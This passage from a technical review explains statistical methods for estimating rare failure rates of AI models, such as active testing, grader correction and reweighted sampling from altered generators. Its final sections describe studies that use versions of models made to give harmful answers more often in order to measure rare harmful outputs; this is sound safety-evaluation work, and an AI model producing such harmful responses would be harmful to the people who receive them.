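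The easiest approach is to use the tested model as its own surrogate and choose outputs by its uncertainty, but Kossen and colleagues recommend this only as a last resort. They trained an image classifier on only 250 pictures of clothing and found that sampling by its own uncertainty was less precise than uniform sampling. A random forest, a much simpler kind of model, was the best surrogate they tried on this task. It was useful because its mistakes differed from the classifier's. For the same reason, a team checking a language model should probably not build the surrogate from a smaller version of that model.

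For classifiers trained on full-sized datasets, Kossen and colleagues used ensembles, groups of separately trained models whose predictions are averaged. Active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as uniform sampling on two simpler image datasets and about half as many on a harder one. A single classifier's uncertainty underestimated the loss on some confidently misclassified images by orders of magnitude, which gave them tiny draw probabilities and would have given them huge weights. Ensembles reduced this problem. They also kept every draw probability at or above a fifth of the uniform one, so no weight can exceed about 5.

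### Filling in the unreviewed outputs

*Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022), a follow-up by the same group, replaces the weights with predictions. Once labeling ends, the surrogate predicts the loss of every output in the pool, and the estimate is the average of those predictions. For a failure rate, this is the average predicted probability of failure. Labels affect the estimate only by improving the surrogate, so the acquisition rule favors outputs that contribute a lot to the estimate and whose labels are likely to improve the surrogate. Outputs no longer have to be chosen at random for review, and a few labels can give an accurate estimate if the surrogate generalizes well.

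The drawback is that any error in the surrogate biases the estimate, which is serious when failures are rare. Suppose a surrogate is right about the High and Medium strata of the code pool but gives each of the 90,000 changes in Low a 0.1% chance of being exploitable, when the true chance is 0.011%. It predicts 90 failures in Low instead of ten, and the estimated rate is 0.38% instead of 0.3%. If Low holds 900 failures that the surrogate doesn't anticipate, the estimate is far too low, and because it uses no weights, finding one of those failures may hardly change it.

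In tests by Ashouritaklimi and colleagues, the prediction-based estimate had the lowest error of any method on one dataset at very small budgets, but its bias persisted as labels accumulated. Its results depended heavily on the surrogate. With a random forest, it did better than uniform sampling on metabolic pathway data but much worse on images.

### Active testing on language models

Retraining a surrogate after every label takes a lot of compute if the surrogate is a large model. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) show in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* that this isn't necessary. Their surrogate is a language model that uses in-context learning, which means it picks up the task from labeled examples in its prompt, without any training. The prompt contains 50 randomly chosen examples, or five for one dataset with long questions. The surrogate stays fixed during the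 loop, so it makes only one prediction for each item in the pool.

They tested Meta's Llama 2 (7 billion and 70 billion parameters) and Google's Gemma 3 (4 billion) on classification tasks with known answers.

| Dataset | Task | Items in the pool | Error rates of the tested models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Is a film-review sentence positive or negative? | 10,000 | 6–42% |
| Subj | Is a sentence objective or subjective? | 6,000 | 4–51% |
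| FPB | Is financial news positive, neutral or negative? | 2,200 | 6–74% |
| HS | Is a forum post hate speech? | 6,000 | 10–89% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice knowledge questions | 7,000 | 35–65% |

With budgets of up to 400 labels, LURE typically estimated the average loss with 32% less error than uniform sampling across the first four datasets. A 7-billion-parameter surrogate worked well for testing a model ten times larger, and Gemma often worked well for testing Llama. The gains disappeared when the surrogate was too weak. On MMLU, a one-billion-parameter Gemma answered 25% of the four-choice questions correctly, which is chance level, and active testing with it was about as precise as uniform sampling.

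The prediction-based estimator did worse than LURE in most of these tests. If the surrogate never changes, the estimator's result stays the same no matter how many labels the experts supply.

A fixed surrogate also lets the team draw all 1,000 outputs on the first day and divide them among several experts, because its predictions don't depend on the new labels. With continual updating, everyone would have to wait whenever a specialist spent a day confirming one exploit.

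A team runs active testing only once, so it can't measure the estimate's error by repeating the process. Berrada and colleagues instead estimate the error from a single run by bootstrapping. They take the weighted losses vₘ × lossₘ, draw the same number from them at random with replacement, and average the draws. They repeat this 1,000 times and use the variance of the averages as their estimate of LURE's mean squared error. Intervals meant to contain the true mean squared error 95% of the time did so 88% of the time overall, and about 94% of the time in most settings with at least 100 labels. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues point out that the method lacks a theoretical guarantee, because it treats the weighted losses as independent when the choice of each output depends on the earlier ones.

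### Adding a correction from cheap predictions

Ashouritaklimi and colleagues keep LURE's weights but apply them to something less variable than the loss. They assume that a cheap grader has given a verdict on every output. Let zᵢ be 1 if the grader flags output i and 0 otherwise, and let z̄ be the share of the pool that it flags. The estimate is

p̂ = (1/M) × Σ vₘ(yₘ − λ(zₘ − z̄)).

The term in z averages zero over the pool, so subtracting any fixed multiple λ of it adds no bias, even if the grader is bad. Setting λ to 0 gives LURE.

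In the pool of four changes, suppose the grader correctly flags only A, and λ is 1. The corrected value for A is 1 − (1 − 0.25) = 0.25, and for each of the others it is 0 − (0 − 0.25) = 0.25. Because all four values are equal, reviewing any two changes with equal probabilities gives an estimate of exactly 25%. With the earlier unequal probabilities, the estimate would be 22%, 23% or 31%, depending on the draws. Review probabilities chosen to suit the raw labels add needless variance after the correction.

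The method therefore also has a new acquisition rule. It draws each output with probability proportional to the size of the corrected value that the surrogate predicts, mixed with a small share of uniform sampling. Experts then spend most of their time on outputs where the grader is likely to be wrong, either flagged outputs that may be harmless or cleared outputs that may be failures.

Tests of the method used four tables of numerical data, such as hourly bicycle rentals, and two sets of images. With up to 500 labels, the method nearly always had a lower median squared error than uniform sampling, LURE or the prediction-based estimator. Plain LURE was less precise than uniform sampling on both image datasets, apparently because the surrogate predicted the losses poorly. The correction reduced the harm from a poor surrogate because the corrected values varied less than the raw losses.

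Ashouritaklimi and colleagues also derive confidence intervals for their estimator, and therefore for LURE. In their tests, 90% intervals reached the right coverage with no more labels than the competing methods needed, and they were usually narrower. The theory applies when the number of labels is large and offers no guarantee for a sample with a handful of failures.

The suggested fixed values for the multiplier λ, 1 and ½, suit a grader whose verdicts track the truth closely, but they can raise the variance when failures are rare. Suppose a grader flags exactly the 1,000 changes in the High stratum, 200 of which are exploitable. Under uniform sampling, a λ of 1 would triple the variance, because the 800 false alarms outnumber the failures that the grader catches. A λ of ½ would still raise the variance by about 17%, while 0.2 would lower it by about 13%. Reviewers can instead estimate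 λ from the labels during the review, and the target is about 0.2 in this example. Estimating λ this way introduces a small bias that shrinks as labels accumulate, and the estimate would be unreliable if the sample contained very few failures.

### When failures are rare

Errors were common in the experiments where models gave right or wrong answers. The image classifiers that Kossen and colleagues tested on full-sized datasets were wrong on 6% to 22% of images, and the language models that Berrada and colleagues tested were wrong on 4% to 89% of items. Even the lowest of these rates is 13 times the failure rate in the code pool. Most of the tests also estimated a graded loss, where every item adds something to the total, whereas 997 out of every 1,000 code changes have a loss of zero. LURE is unbiased at any failure rate, but these experiments don't show that its gains in precision would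 hold when failures are this rare.

A surrogate also has few failures to learn from at first. At a failure rate of 0.3%, fifty random labels from the code pool contain no failures about 86% of the time. Berrada and colleagues chose their 50 examples to match the true class proportions, which at this rate would mean including no failures. A team can instead put known failures from earlier audits in the prompt, as long as it excludes them from the estimate.

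Unfamiliar failures then get the smallest review probabilities. Suppose 50 of the 300 exploitable changes misuse encryption in a way that the surrogate rates as safe. Berrada and colleagues set their floor at a tenth of the uniform probability, which in this pool gives each of the 50 about a 0.1% chance of review in a run of 1,000 labels. About 95% of runs would include none of them, and their estimates would average 0.25%. The other 5% would nearly always include just one, and its weight of about 10 would add a percentage point to the estimate.

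One of their failed tests resembles this situation. They used the 70-billion-parameter Llama as the surrogate for testing a model of the same size on film reviews, and after 400 labels the error was 3.4 times that of uniform sampling. They traced the problem to 136 of the 10,000 sentences, on which the tested model had a very high loss. About two thirds of these had wrong labels. The surrogate had presumably predicted the sensible answer too, which gave the sentences low review probabilities and large weights. Removing the 136 sentences solved the problem. A real failure that the surrogate doesn't expect would distort the estimate in the same way.

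All three sets of experiments mainly compare median squared errors over many repeated runs. This is the usual practice in this literature, but it would hide much of the error from the rare runs that go badly wrong. In the code pool, sampling in proportion to the failure probability has a median squared error about one-eighth that of uniform sampling, although the two designs have the same mean squared error.

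A floor on the selection probabilities limits the error, much as mixing in uniform sampling does. With the proportional rule, a floor at a tenth of the uniform probability lowers the relative standard error in the code pool to a little under 40%, and a floor at a fifth, as in the 2021 experiments, lowers it to about 30%. Both errors are still larger than the square-root rule gives without a floor.

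If a run contains only familiar failures, the bootstrap estimate of error doesn't account for any other kinds that the run missed. The standard errors of stratified and importance samples have the same limitation.

Updating the surrogate helps most when failures share features it can learn to recognize. Suppose Low holds 900 failures, all in 4,500 changes that touch encryption code. The fixed square-root design then has a relative standard error of 37%. A team could stop halfway, refit the surrogate to the first 500 labels and use it to choose the rest. The first half would contain at least one encryption failure in about 87% of runs. If one example were enough for the surrogate to recognize the others, which is optimistic, the relative standard error would fall to about 29%, the same as for uniform sampling. With the proportional rule and no floor, only about 15% of runs would find an encryption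 failure in the first half, and in the rest the surrogate would have no example to learn from.

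## Combining a cheap grader with expert labels

In the running example, a cheap grader can judge all 100,000 code changes, while the team can afford only 1,000 expert labels. Most of the methods so far use a cheap score only to choose which changes the experts read. A team can also include the grader's verdicts in the estimate, as Ashouritaklimi and colleagues do in their version of active testing, and use the expert labels to correct them. This works well when the outcome is common and the grader is good. When failures are rare, even a grader that is right 99% of the time can make the estimate less precise than it would be without one.

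### What a grader reports on its own

Suppose the grader flags 90% of the exploitable changes (its sensitivity) and 1% of the sound ones (its false positive rate).

| | Exploitable | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 270 | 997 | 1,267 |
| Cleared | 30 | 98,703 | 98,733 |
| Total | 300 | 99,700 | 100,000 |

The grader makes 1,027 mistakes, so its accuracy is 99%. But it flags 1.27% of the pool, more than four times the true failure rate of 0.3%. If p is the failure rate, r the sensitivity and f the false positive rate, the share flagged is

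q = rp + f(1 − p),

and its error, as a fraction of the true rate, is roughly f/p − (1 − r). Missed failures can lower the measured rate by no more than the share missed, here 10%. False positives have no such limit, because f stays the same as p shrinks. That is why the measured rate nearly doubles in the example from Dobi and colleagues, where the failure rate and the false positive rate are both 0.1%. If the failure rate were 0.01%, a grader with that false positive rate and 90% sensitivity would report 0.11%, which is eleven times too high.

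The false positives also make improvements look smaller. With the same grader, if a developer halved the true failure rate from 0.1% to 0.05%, the measured rate would fall by only about a quarter, from 0.19% to 0.14%.

Pinterest therefore tunes its grader's instructions to produce as few false positives as possible while keeping sensitivity above a set level. According to Dobi and colleagues, the false positives are usually borderline cases and rarely harmless content. Pinterest still counts them as errors because the metric has to follow the written policy.

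### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Anyone who knows the grader's error rates can solve the formula for the true failure rate:

p = (q − f) / (r − f).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and medical researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In the code pool it gives (1.267% − 1%)/(0.90 − 0.01), or 0.3%, which is the true rate.

The corrected estimate of the failure rate depends heavily on the assumed false positive rate, f. A value of 0.9% gives an estimate of 0.41%, 1.1% gives 0.19%, and anything above 1.27% gives a negative failure rate.

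Estimating f, the rate at which the grader flags sound changes, takes expert labels. In a random sample of 1,000 changes, about 997 are sound and the grader flags about ten of those. The estimate of f then has a standard error of 0.32 percentage points, slightly more than the failure rate. Estimating the corrected rate with a relative standard error of 10% would take labels on about 139,000 sound changes, even if the sensitivity were known exactly. Measuring the failure rate directly to the same precision, with no grader, takes about 33,000 labels. The sensitivity is even harder to estimate, because the sample contains only about three failures. About 5% of samples contain none, so the corrected rate can't be calculated from them.

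Using a curated set of known failures and known sound changes would take less expert review, but the grader's error rates on it may differ from those in the pool. Dobi and colleagues warn that the rates differ when high-risk or widely viewed items are harder to judge, so they estimate them on a subsample drawn with the same probabilities as the main sample. Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected rate. It applies the correction when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between the grader and human reviewers approaches the smallest change the metric is meant to detect. For the code grader, false positives make up 79% of the measured rate.

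### Prediction-powered estimation

Prediction-powered estimation corrects the grader without estimating its error rates separately.

1. Have the grader judge every output, and average the verdicts.
2. Send some outputs to experts, each with a known review probability.
3. For each reviewed output, subtract the grader's verdict from the expert's, and divide by the review probability.
4. Add up these differences, divide by the size of the pool, and add the result to the grader's average.

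If zᵢ is the grader's verdict on output i (1 for a flag, 0 otherwise), yᵢ is the expert label, πᵢ is the review probability, and Rᵢ is 1 if an expert reviews the output and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

p̂ = (1/N) × Σ [zᵢ + (yᵢ − zᵢ)Rᵢ/πᵢ], summed over the whole pool.

In a uniform sample of 1,000 code changes, experts will on average overturn ten of the grader's flags and find 0.3 failures it missed. The average correction is therefore −0.97 percentage points, which lowers the grader's 1.27% flag rate to an estimated failure rate of 0.3%.

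The estimate is unbiased whatever verdicts the grader gives. Rᵢ averages πᵢ over repeated samples, so the term for output i averages zᵢ + (yᵢ − zᵢ), which is yᵢ. The average estimate would be the same even if the grader's verdicts were random or always wrong.

The grader's quality affects only the variance. In an expert-only estimate of the number of failures, each failure adds its weight minus 1 to the variance. With the correction, each grader mistake adds its weight minus 1 instead. In a uniform sample of 1,000, where every weight is 100, the correction therefore raises the variance from 29,700 (300 failures × 99) to 101,673 (1,027 mistakes × 99).

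The plain correction therefore helps only if the grader makes fewer mistakes than there are failures, that is, when more than half of its flags are right. In the code pool, 21% are right. Per output, the grader's mean squared error is 0.0103, compared with a variance of 0.0030 for an expert label. To break even, a grader with 90% sensitivity would need a false positive rate of about 0.27%.

### Scaling the correction, and a better use of the verdicts

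The team can reduce the damage by multiplying every verdict by a coefficient λ between 0 and 1. The estimate stays unbiased for any λ chosen in advance. With uniform sampling, the best λ is almost exactly the share of flags that are correct, so each flag counts as 0.21 of a failure. The table compares this with the other uses of the same grader, each with 1,000 expert labels.

| Use of the grader | Expected labels on flagged changes | Variance of the estimated number of failures | Relative standard error |
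|---|---|---|---|
| None (uniform sample) | 13 | 30,000 | 58% |
| Rogan-Gladen, error rates from the same labels | 13 | 128,000 | 119% |
| Plain correction | 13 | 102,000 | 106% |
| Correction with λ = 0.21 | 13 | 24,000 | 52% |
| Verdicts used only to set Neyman quotas | 232 | 5,000 | 24% |

The best coefficient λ reduces the variance by about 19%, but the team loses some of that reduction in practice because it has to estimate λ. If it used an earlier round of 1,000 labels on uniformly sampled changes, the estimate would depend on about 13 flagged changes, and its error would remove nearly a third of the reduction.

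Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, for yes-or-no verdicts and a uniformly chosen set of labels, the version with the best λ has the lowest variance that any standard estimator can reach in large samples. They also prove that the Rogan-Gladen estimate is less precise than the plain correction unless the grader is perfect.

To get more from this grader, a team therefore has to change which outputs the experts read. If it splits the pool into flagged and cleared changes and sets Neyman quotas, 232 labels go to the flagged group and 768 to the cleared group, and the variance falls about sixfold. Adding the correction doesn't help, because every change in a stratum has the same verdict and the verdicts cancel out. About three quarters of the remaining variance comes from the 30 failures that the grader missed. Only about one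 sample in five includes any of them, and the estimated failure rate in the other samples averages 0.27%.

Scaling improves on the plain correction by a similar amount when outcomes are common. Chen and colleagues simulated sets of 2,000 items, 10% to 90% of them positive, with 20 to 200 human labels and graders whose sensitivity and specificity (the share of negatives that the grader labels negative) were 60% to 80%. The scaled intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those from the plain correction. With the weakest grader, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the scaled ones.

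They also tested the methods on human preferences between answers from Claude Opus 4 and each of three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as graders. Using a tenth of the human labels, or 41 to 49 per comparison, they calculated 90% intervals for Claude's win rate in 1,000 random splits. The scaled version's intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide, against 35 to 44 for the plain correction and 76 to 96 for Rogan-Gladen. In three of the six combinations of grader and opponent, intervals based on the grader alone never contained the true win rate. However, a simple average of the same human labels would give an interval about 24 to 26 points wide by the usual formula, so graders this weak seem to have added nothing.

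### Active statistical inference

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, combine the correction with unequal review probabilities. Experts mostly read the outputs on which the grader is likely to be wrong, and the estimate relies on the grader elsewhere. The best review probability for an output is proportional to

√(expected squared difference between the expert label and the grader's verdict).

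The reasoning is the same as for the square-root rule in importance sampling, with the grader's expected error in place of the probability of failure.

They tested the method on three existing datasets, comparing it with a plain average of human labels or measurements and with the prediction-powered estimate from a uniform sample. The table shows how many fewer labels it needed for an interval of the same width.

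| What they estimated | Saving against labels alone | Saving against uniform review with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of Joe Biden's messaging after the 2020 election | Over 85% | About 25% |
| Approval of Donald Trump's messaging | Over 70% | About 25% |
| Relationship between age and income in California | About 80% | Over 60% |
| Link between a chemical modification of proteins and disordered structure | Over 75% | 20–25% |

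In the survey and protein data, most of the saving came from the correction, and choosing what to label added a smaller amount. In the code pool, however, choosing what to review reduces the variance by 83%, while the correction reduces it by at most 19%.

The version that Zrnic and Candès used for yes-or-no labels would also do badly there. It makes the review probability proportional to the chance that the model's more likely answer is wrong, without taking the square root. Nearly every code change is more likely to be sound than exploitable, so this rule amounts to sampling in proportion to the failure probability. Even with perfect probabilities, that design is no more precise than a uniform sample. Zrnic and Candès mix in some uniform sampling to guard against confident but wrong predictions. In the version that updates the model during labeling, half of the design is uniform by default,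 which would reduce the relative standard error in the High, Medium and Low example from 57% to 27%.

Updating the model matters most when it starts out poor. One experiment began with a model of survey answers trained on only ten people and refitted it after every 100 new responses. This required 40% to 45% fewer labels than never updating, and 30% to 35% fewer than uniform review. Without updates, the model's uncertainty was so unreliable that using it to choose what to label could be worse than uniform review.

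### How many outputs to grade for each expert label

These methods start from a fixed pool of outputs and a fixed number of expert labels. A team that can generate more outputs also has to decide how to split its budget between the grader and the experts. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) derives the best split for estimating the failure rate of the process that produces the outputs.

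Let V be the variance of an expert label, M the grader's mean squared error, cₑ the cost of an expert label and c₉ the cost of a verdict. Suppose the grader judges T outputs and an expert reviews each with the same probability π. The variance of the estimate is (V − M + M/π)/T, and the cost is T(cₑπ + c₉). For a budget B, the variance is therefore

(cₑπ + c₉)(V − M + M/π) / B.

A higher π makes the first bracket larger, because each output costs more, and makes the second smaller, because experts catch more of the grader's errors. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best fixed review rate,

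π = √((c₉/cₑ) × M/(V − M)).

If M is at least V × cₑ/(cₑ + c₉), the best rate is 1, which means reviewing everything and ignoring the grader. For a cheap grader, this threshold is close to V, so the grader is worth using under roughly the earlier condition that mistakes must be rarer than failures. A grader with M above V is not worth using under this rule even if it is free.

When the review probability can differ between outputs, the best rule is

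π(x) = γ√u(x), capped at 1,

where u(x) is the grader's expected squared error on output x. In the simplest case, in which no probability reaches 1, γ is √((c₉/cₑ)/(V − M)). Otherwise the experts read every output whose expected error is above a threshold, and a computer finds the best threshold by trying a range of values.

Suppose an expert label costs $84, a grader verdict costs 10 cents and the budget is $84,000. The table gives the relative standard error for the original code grader and for a better one with a false positive rate of 0.1%. It assumes the team knows how often each grader's flags and clearances are wrong.

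| Review rule | Grader with 1% false positives | Grader with 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels only | 58% | 58% |
| Best fixed rate | 58% (ignores the grader) | 39% |
| Best varying rate | 25% | 22% |

With the better grader, the fixed-rate rule grades about 32,000 outputs and sends 3% of them to experts, while the varying-rate rule grades about 58,000 and sends 44% of the flagged outputs and 1.5% of the cleared ones. With the original grader, the varying-rate rule sends every flagged output and 4% of the cleared ones, or about 240 flagged and 740 cleared outputs, almost the same as the Neyman quotas. Cutting false positives tenfold makes little difference once the experts' time goes to the right outputs. Angelopoulos and colleagues saw the same pattern in simulations with yes-or-no labels. When the grader's error rate was above V, a fixed rate gave no benefit, but a varying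 rate could still reduce the error substantially if the grader's mistakes were concentrated in identifiable places.

The rules assume every expert label costs the same. Confirming a real failure takes longer, so a label on a flagged change would cost more than $84, and experts would review somewhat fewer flagged changes under the best design.

### Tests on real data

Angelopoulos and colleagues tried the rules on four datasets.

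| Dataset | Quantity estimated | Expensive rater | Cheap grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | How often GPT-4 beats Claude 2.1 | Majority of ten verdicts from Gemini 1.5 Flash | A small Gemma 3 model trained on other comparisons |
| AttributedQA | Share of answers that are correct and supported by the cited text | People | An 11-billion-parameter T5 model |
| ImageNet | Accuracy of an image classifier | People | The classifier's own confidence |
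| Seahorse | Share of summaries supported by the source | People | A trained mT5 model |

In the Chatbot Arena test, both raters were language models, which probably made it easier for the cheap one to predict the expensive one's ratings. V, M and the other settings came from comparisons between different models. To bring the typical error down to five percentage points, the varying rule needed about 40% of the budget that the expensive rater would have needed alone. When the test kept only the quarters of comparisons with the highest and lowest stated uncertainty, the rule needed about 50%, but its advantage over the fixed rate was much larger.

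In a separate set of tests on all four datasets, Angelopoulos and colleagues had the expensive rater label the first 200 items and estimated the settings from those labels. Both rules still beat the expensive rater alone. The varying rule was barely better than the fixed rate on AttributedQA, the unfiltered Chatbot Arena data and ImageNet, because the graders' stated uncertainty poorly predicted their mistakes. A version given the actual mistakes often did far better. On Seahorse, the grader was too weak for any rule to gain much. The paper concludes that the fixed rate always gave a substantial improvement, which overstates the gain on Seahorse.

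None of the four quantities is a rare failure, and starting with 200 labels would not work in the code pool. About 55% of such samples contain no exploitable change, and the estimate of V would then be zero, so the team would ignore the grader under the rule. Angelopoulos and colleagues also combine the first 200 labels with the later estimate, giving more weight to whichever appears more precise. They describe the result as unbiased, but the weights depend on the same 200 labels. When failures are rare, a starting sample with few of them looks more precise than it is and can get too much weight. Reusing pilot labels in stratified sampling causes the same bias.

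### When the grader is wrongly certain

Every rule that varies the review probability relies on an estimate of where the grader goes wrong. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the damage from a bad estimate depends on how far it lowers the review probability of outputs the grader gets wrong. Overestimating the grader's errors wastes some labels, but underestimating them can produce enormous weights.

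Suppose the team uses the plain correction in the code pool with square-root review probabilities. If it knows the true error rates, it expects to review 395 flagged and 605 cleared changes, and the relative standard error is 28%. If it instead relies on a grader that estimates a one in ten million chance that a cleared change is exploitable, when the true chance is three in 10,000, the experts read only about 27 of the 98,733 cleared changes. Each missed failure then has a weight of about 3,650, and the relative standard error is 110%.

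Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, deal with this by choosing a design somewhere between the grader's suggestion and uniform review. If aᵢ is the suggested review probability and b is the uniform one, their preferred mixture is proportional to

aᵢ^(1−ρ) × b^ρ,

rescaled to fit the budget. A ρ of 0 follows the grader completely, and a ρ of 1 is uniform review.

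To choose ρ, Li and colleagues first collect some labels at random and train a model on them to predict the grader's squared error for each output. For any ρ, those predictions imply a variance for the final estimate. Because the predictions may be wrong, they choose the ρ that gives the lowest variance under the most damaging change to the predicted errors, up to a fixed limit on the total change. A larger limit moves the design closer to uniform review. They set the limit by cross-validation, testing different values on labels held back from training.

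In the code pool, a mixture with ρ = 0.5 would have a relative standard error of about 28%, even though the grader is overconfident. The error is 110% when following the grader and 106% for uniform review with the plain correction. The mixture works because even a small move toward uniform review assigns hundreds of expert labels to the changes the grader cleared, while flagged changes keep a high chance of review.

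Li and colleagues prove that, with many labels and an accurate model of the grader's errors, the best mixture has a variance no higher than that of either design it combines. They tested the method on the same election survey and census data as the 2024 paper. With little training data, following the model's uncertainty was worse than uniform review, while the mixture was at least as good as both in every test. They also used GPT-4o's labels and stated confidence on three text tasks: finding right-leaning news articles, measuring whether hedged requests seem more polite, and finding misinformation in headlines. GPT-4o was often overconfident, and following its confidence often gave very wide intervals. The mixture was essentially never worse than either alternative. They acknowledge that a poorly chosen limit on the imaginary opponent can leave the design too close to uniform review or too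 far from it.

The guarantee is that the mixture does no worse than uniform review with the plain correction, but in the code pool that baseline is already much worse than using no grader. For the guarantee to mean much, a team would also need to scale the verdicts by λ or replace them with realistic failure probabilities.

The preferred mixture also keeps any zero review probability at zero when ρ is below 1. If a grader assigns complete certainty to some outputs, nobody will review them, and the estimate is no longer unbiased. Averaging the two probabilities, as Zrnic and Candès did, avoids this because every output keeps at least ρ times its chance under uniform sampling.

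Finally, the labels used to train the model on the grader's errors have to include some of those errors. In the code pool, a random sample of 200 changes would contain about two false alarms, but 94% of such samples would contain none of the failures that the grader missed. Training would then provide no evidence that the grader ever clears an exploitable change, and the only protection would be the limit that the team set on the imaginary opponent.

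## Generating outputs in which failures are more common

Experts can't find a failure in a pool of outputs that contains none. If a model writes an exploitable code change once in a million, a pool of 100,000 changes has about a 90% chance of containing none. Having experts read the whole pool would cost $8.4 million at $84 a label, and they would most likely report a failure rate of zero. If the pool did contain a failure, the rate they reported would be at least ten times the model's actual rate.

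Enlarging the pool reduces error slowly. A relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 failures, which at one failure per million outputs means about 100 million outputs. Running a cheap grader on them at 10 cents a verdict would cost $10 million. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the grader would flag about 100,000 sound changes along with the 100 exploitable ones.

Evaluators can instead change how they generate the outputs, so that failures turn up more often, and then correct the estimate for the change.

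### Weighting by a ratio of probabilities

A language model writes text in short pieces called tokens and gives every possible next token a probability. Anyone with access to those probabilities can calculate how likely the model was to write a given text by multiplying the probabilities of the text's tokens.

Suppose a team also has an altered generator, a version of the model that fails more often. Write P(x) for the probability that the real model writes output x, and Q(x) for the probability that the altered one does. The team draws n outputs from the altered generator, labels them, and estimates the real model's failure rate as

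p̂ = (1/n) × Σ yᵢ P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ).

If the altered generator is 1,000 times as likely as the real model to write a certain flawed change, each copy of that change counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is unbiased for the same reason as the Hansen-Hurwitz estimate, provided that the altered generator's probability Q(x) isn't zero for any failure the real model could write.

The table shows a hypothetical model that fails once in a million outputs, in one of two ways. The team draws 1,000 outputs from an altered generator and labels them all.

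| Flaw | Real model | Altered generator | Weight | Expected number in 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password left in the code | 0.8 in a million | 1 in 10 | 0.000008 | 100 |
| Mishandled encryption key | 0.2 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

With 100 password failures, the estimate depends on whether the sample also includes an encryption failure:

- Without one: 100 × 0.000008 / 1,000 = 0.8 in a million.
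- With one: (100 × 0.000008 + 0.02) / 1,000 = 20.8 in a million.

About 99 samples in 100 contain no encryption failure. Their estimates are 20% too low on average, with an apparent relative standard error of about 10%. The remaining sample gives an estimate 21 times too high. Mixing in ordinary samples, which limited the weights in importance sampling, wouldn't help here, because a half-and-half mixture only keeps weights below 2 and the weight that causes the error is 0.02.

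*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* uses the term *under-coverage* for cases where an altered generator produces many failures but rarely produces some of those that matter under the real model.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested the basic approach on 313 harmful requests and five openly available models with safety training. For each request, they drew 1,000 responses from an altered version of the model that gave harmful answers more often, and compared the reweighted estimate with a direct count from 10,000 ordinary responses. An automatic judge decided which responses were harmful. The estimates generally agreed with the direct counts, and in their experiments the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting. The comparison leaves out requests for which the 10,000 ordinary responses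 contained no harmful answer, so it provides little evidence about the rarest failures.

Each estimate also applies to only one request. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword the requests, the estimated probability could change by several orders of magnitude. For one request, the most harmful of 25 rewordings raised the estimate from about one in a million to 19%. A team that wants a failure rate for live use therefore has to sample requests as well as responses.

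### Learning which questions cause failures

In May 2026, Kim and colleagues published a method that changes the questions rather than the model. They wrote nine templates for school mathematics problems, each with blanks for names and numbers that allow about 100,000 versions.

1. Make every value in every blank equally likely.
2. Draw a batch of questions and check the model's answers.
3. Raise the probability of the names and numbers that appear in the questions it got wrong.
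4. Repeat for ten rounds, then mix in between 10% and 50% of ordinary questions.
5. Estimate the failure rate, weighting each question by its original probability divided by its new one.

The model answered each question several times. It failed a question if its most common answer was wrong, and a program could check this by comparing that answer with the known correct one.

The method assumes that failures cluster on a few values, and sometimes they did. On a problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. The method reduced the number of questions most for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on a problem where 81% of failures involved the number 35. With 16 answers per question, it needed 1/156 as many questions as uniform sampling to get an equally narrow interval. With four answers per question it saved almost nothing, because voting among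 so few answers leaves many random errors, which don't depend on the numbers in the question. On another problem template, where the same model failed 2.6% of the time and the failures were spread out, the method saved nothing even with 16 answers.

A team could describe requests for code in the same way, with blanks for the programming language, the library and the task. The method would work if insecure code clustered on a few of those values. But it updates its probabilities only when a round produces failures. At one failure in a million, a round of 500 questions would contain no failures more than 99.9% of the time.

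### Moving effort to promising partial outputs

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues published Weighted Ensemble, a method they adapted from physics simulations. The original model writes all the text, but a program decides which unfinished responses the model continues.

Suppose the model has written the first few words of 1,000 responses to one prompt, each with a weight of 0.001. Ten of them look as if they might end in a failure. The program fills 500 places with copies of those ten and the other 500 with a random selection from the remaining 990. The ten had a total weight of 0.01, so each copy gets 0.01/500, or 0.00002. Each of the others gets 0.99/500, or 0.00198. The model then continues all 1,000 separately, and the program repeats the grouping and selection at intervals. The total weight of the responses that turn out to be failures is the estimate of the failure rate. It is unbiased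 however badly the program groups the responses, because copying and selecting responses never changes a group's total weight.

An automatic classifier can infer little from the first few words of a response, so the program first groups partial outputs by the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while writing. Later, the program groups them by the classifier's score for the partial text. Precision depends on partial outputs in the same group having a similar chance of ending in failure.

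The first test used a tiny model that writes children's stories, a few of which turn toxic. For one prompt, a direct count of about a million stories put the toxic rate at 1.24 in 100,000. The best version of the method needed about half as many samples as direct sampling. Grouping by the classifier's score alone needed more than twice as many, and random grouping gave an estimate of zero in 91% of runs. Averaged over 40 runs, the better versions came within about 4% of the direct count, but that count includes only about 13 toxic stories and is uncertain by about 28%. Even with the best version, a single run of 14,336 samples was typically off by 1.6 times the true rate.

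They also tested harmful requests on Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, using 1,024 responses per run. The averages over five runs were 14% to 26% away from the direct counts, compared with 31% to 129% for the method of Angell and colleagues. But these failures weren't very rare, at 0.25% to 3.8%. For the two requests with the highest failure rates, estimates from plain sampling would have varied about as much from run to run, or less.

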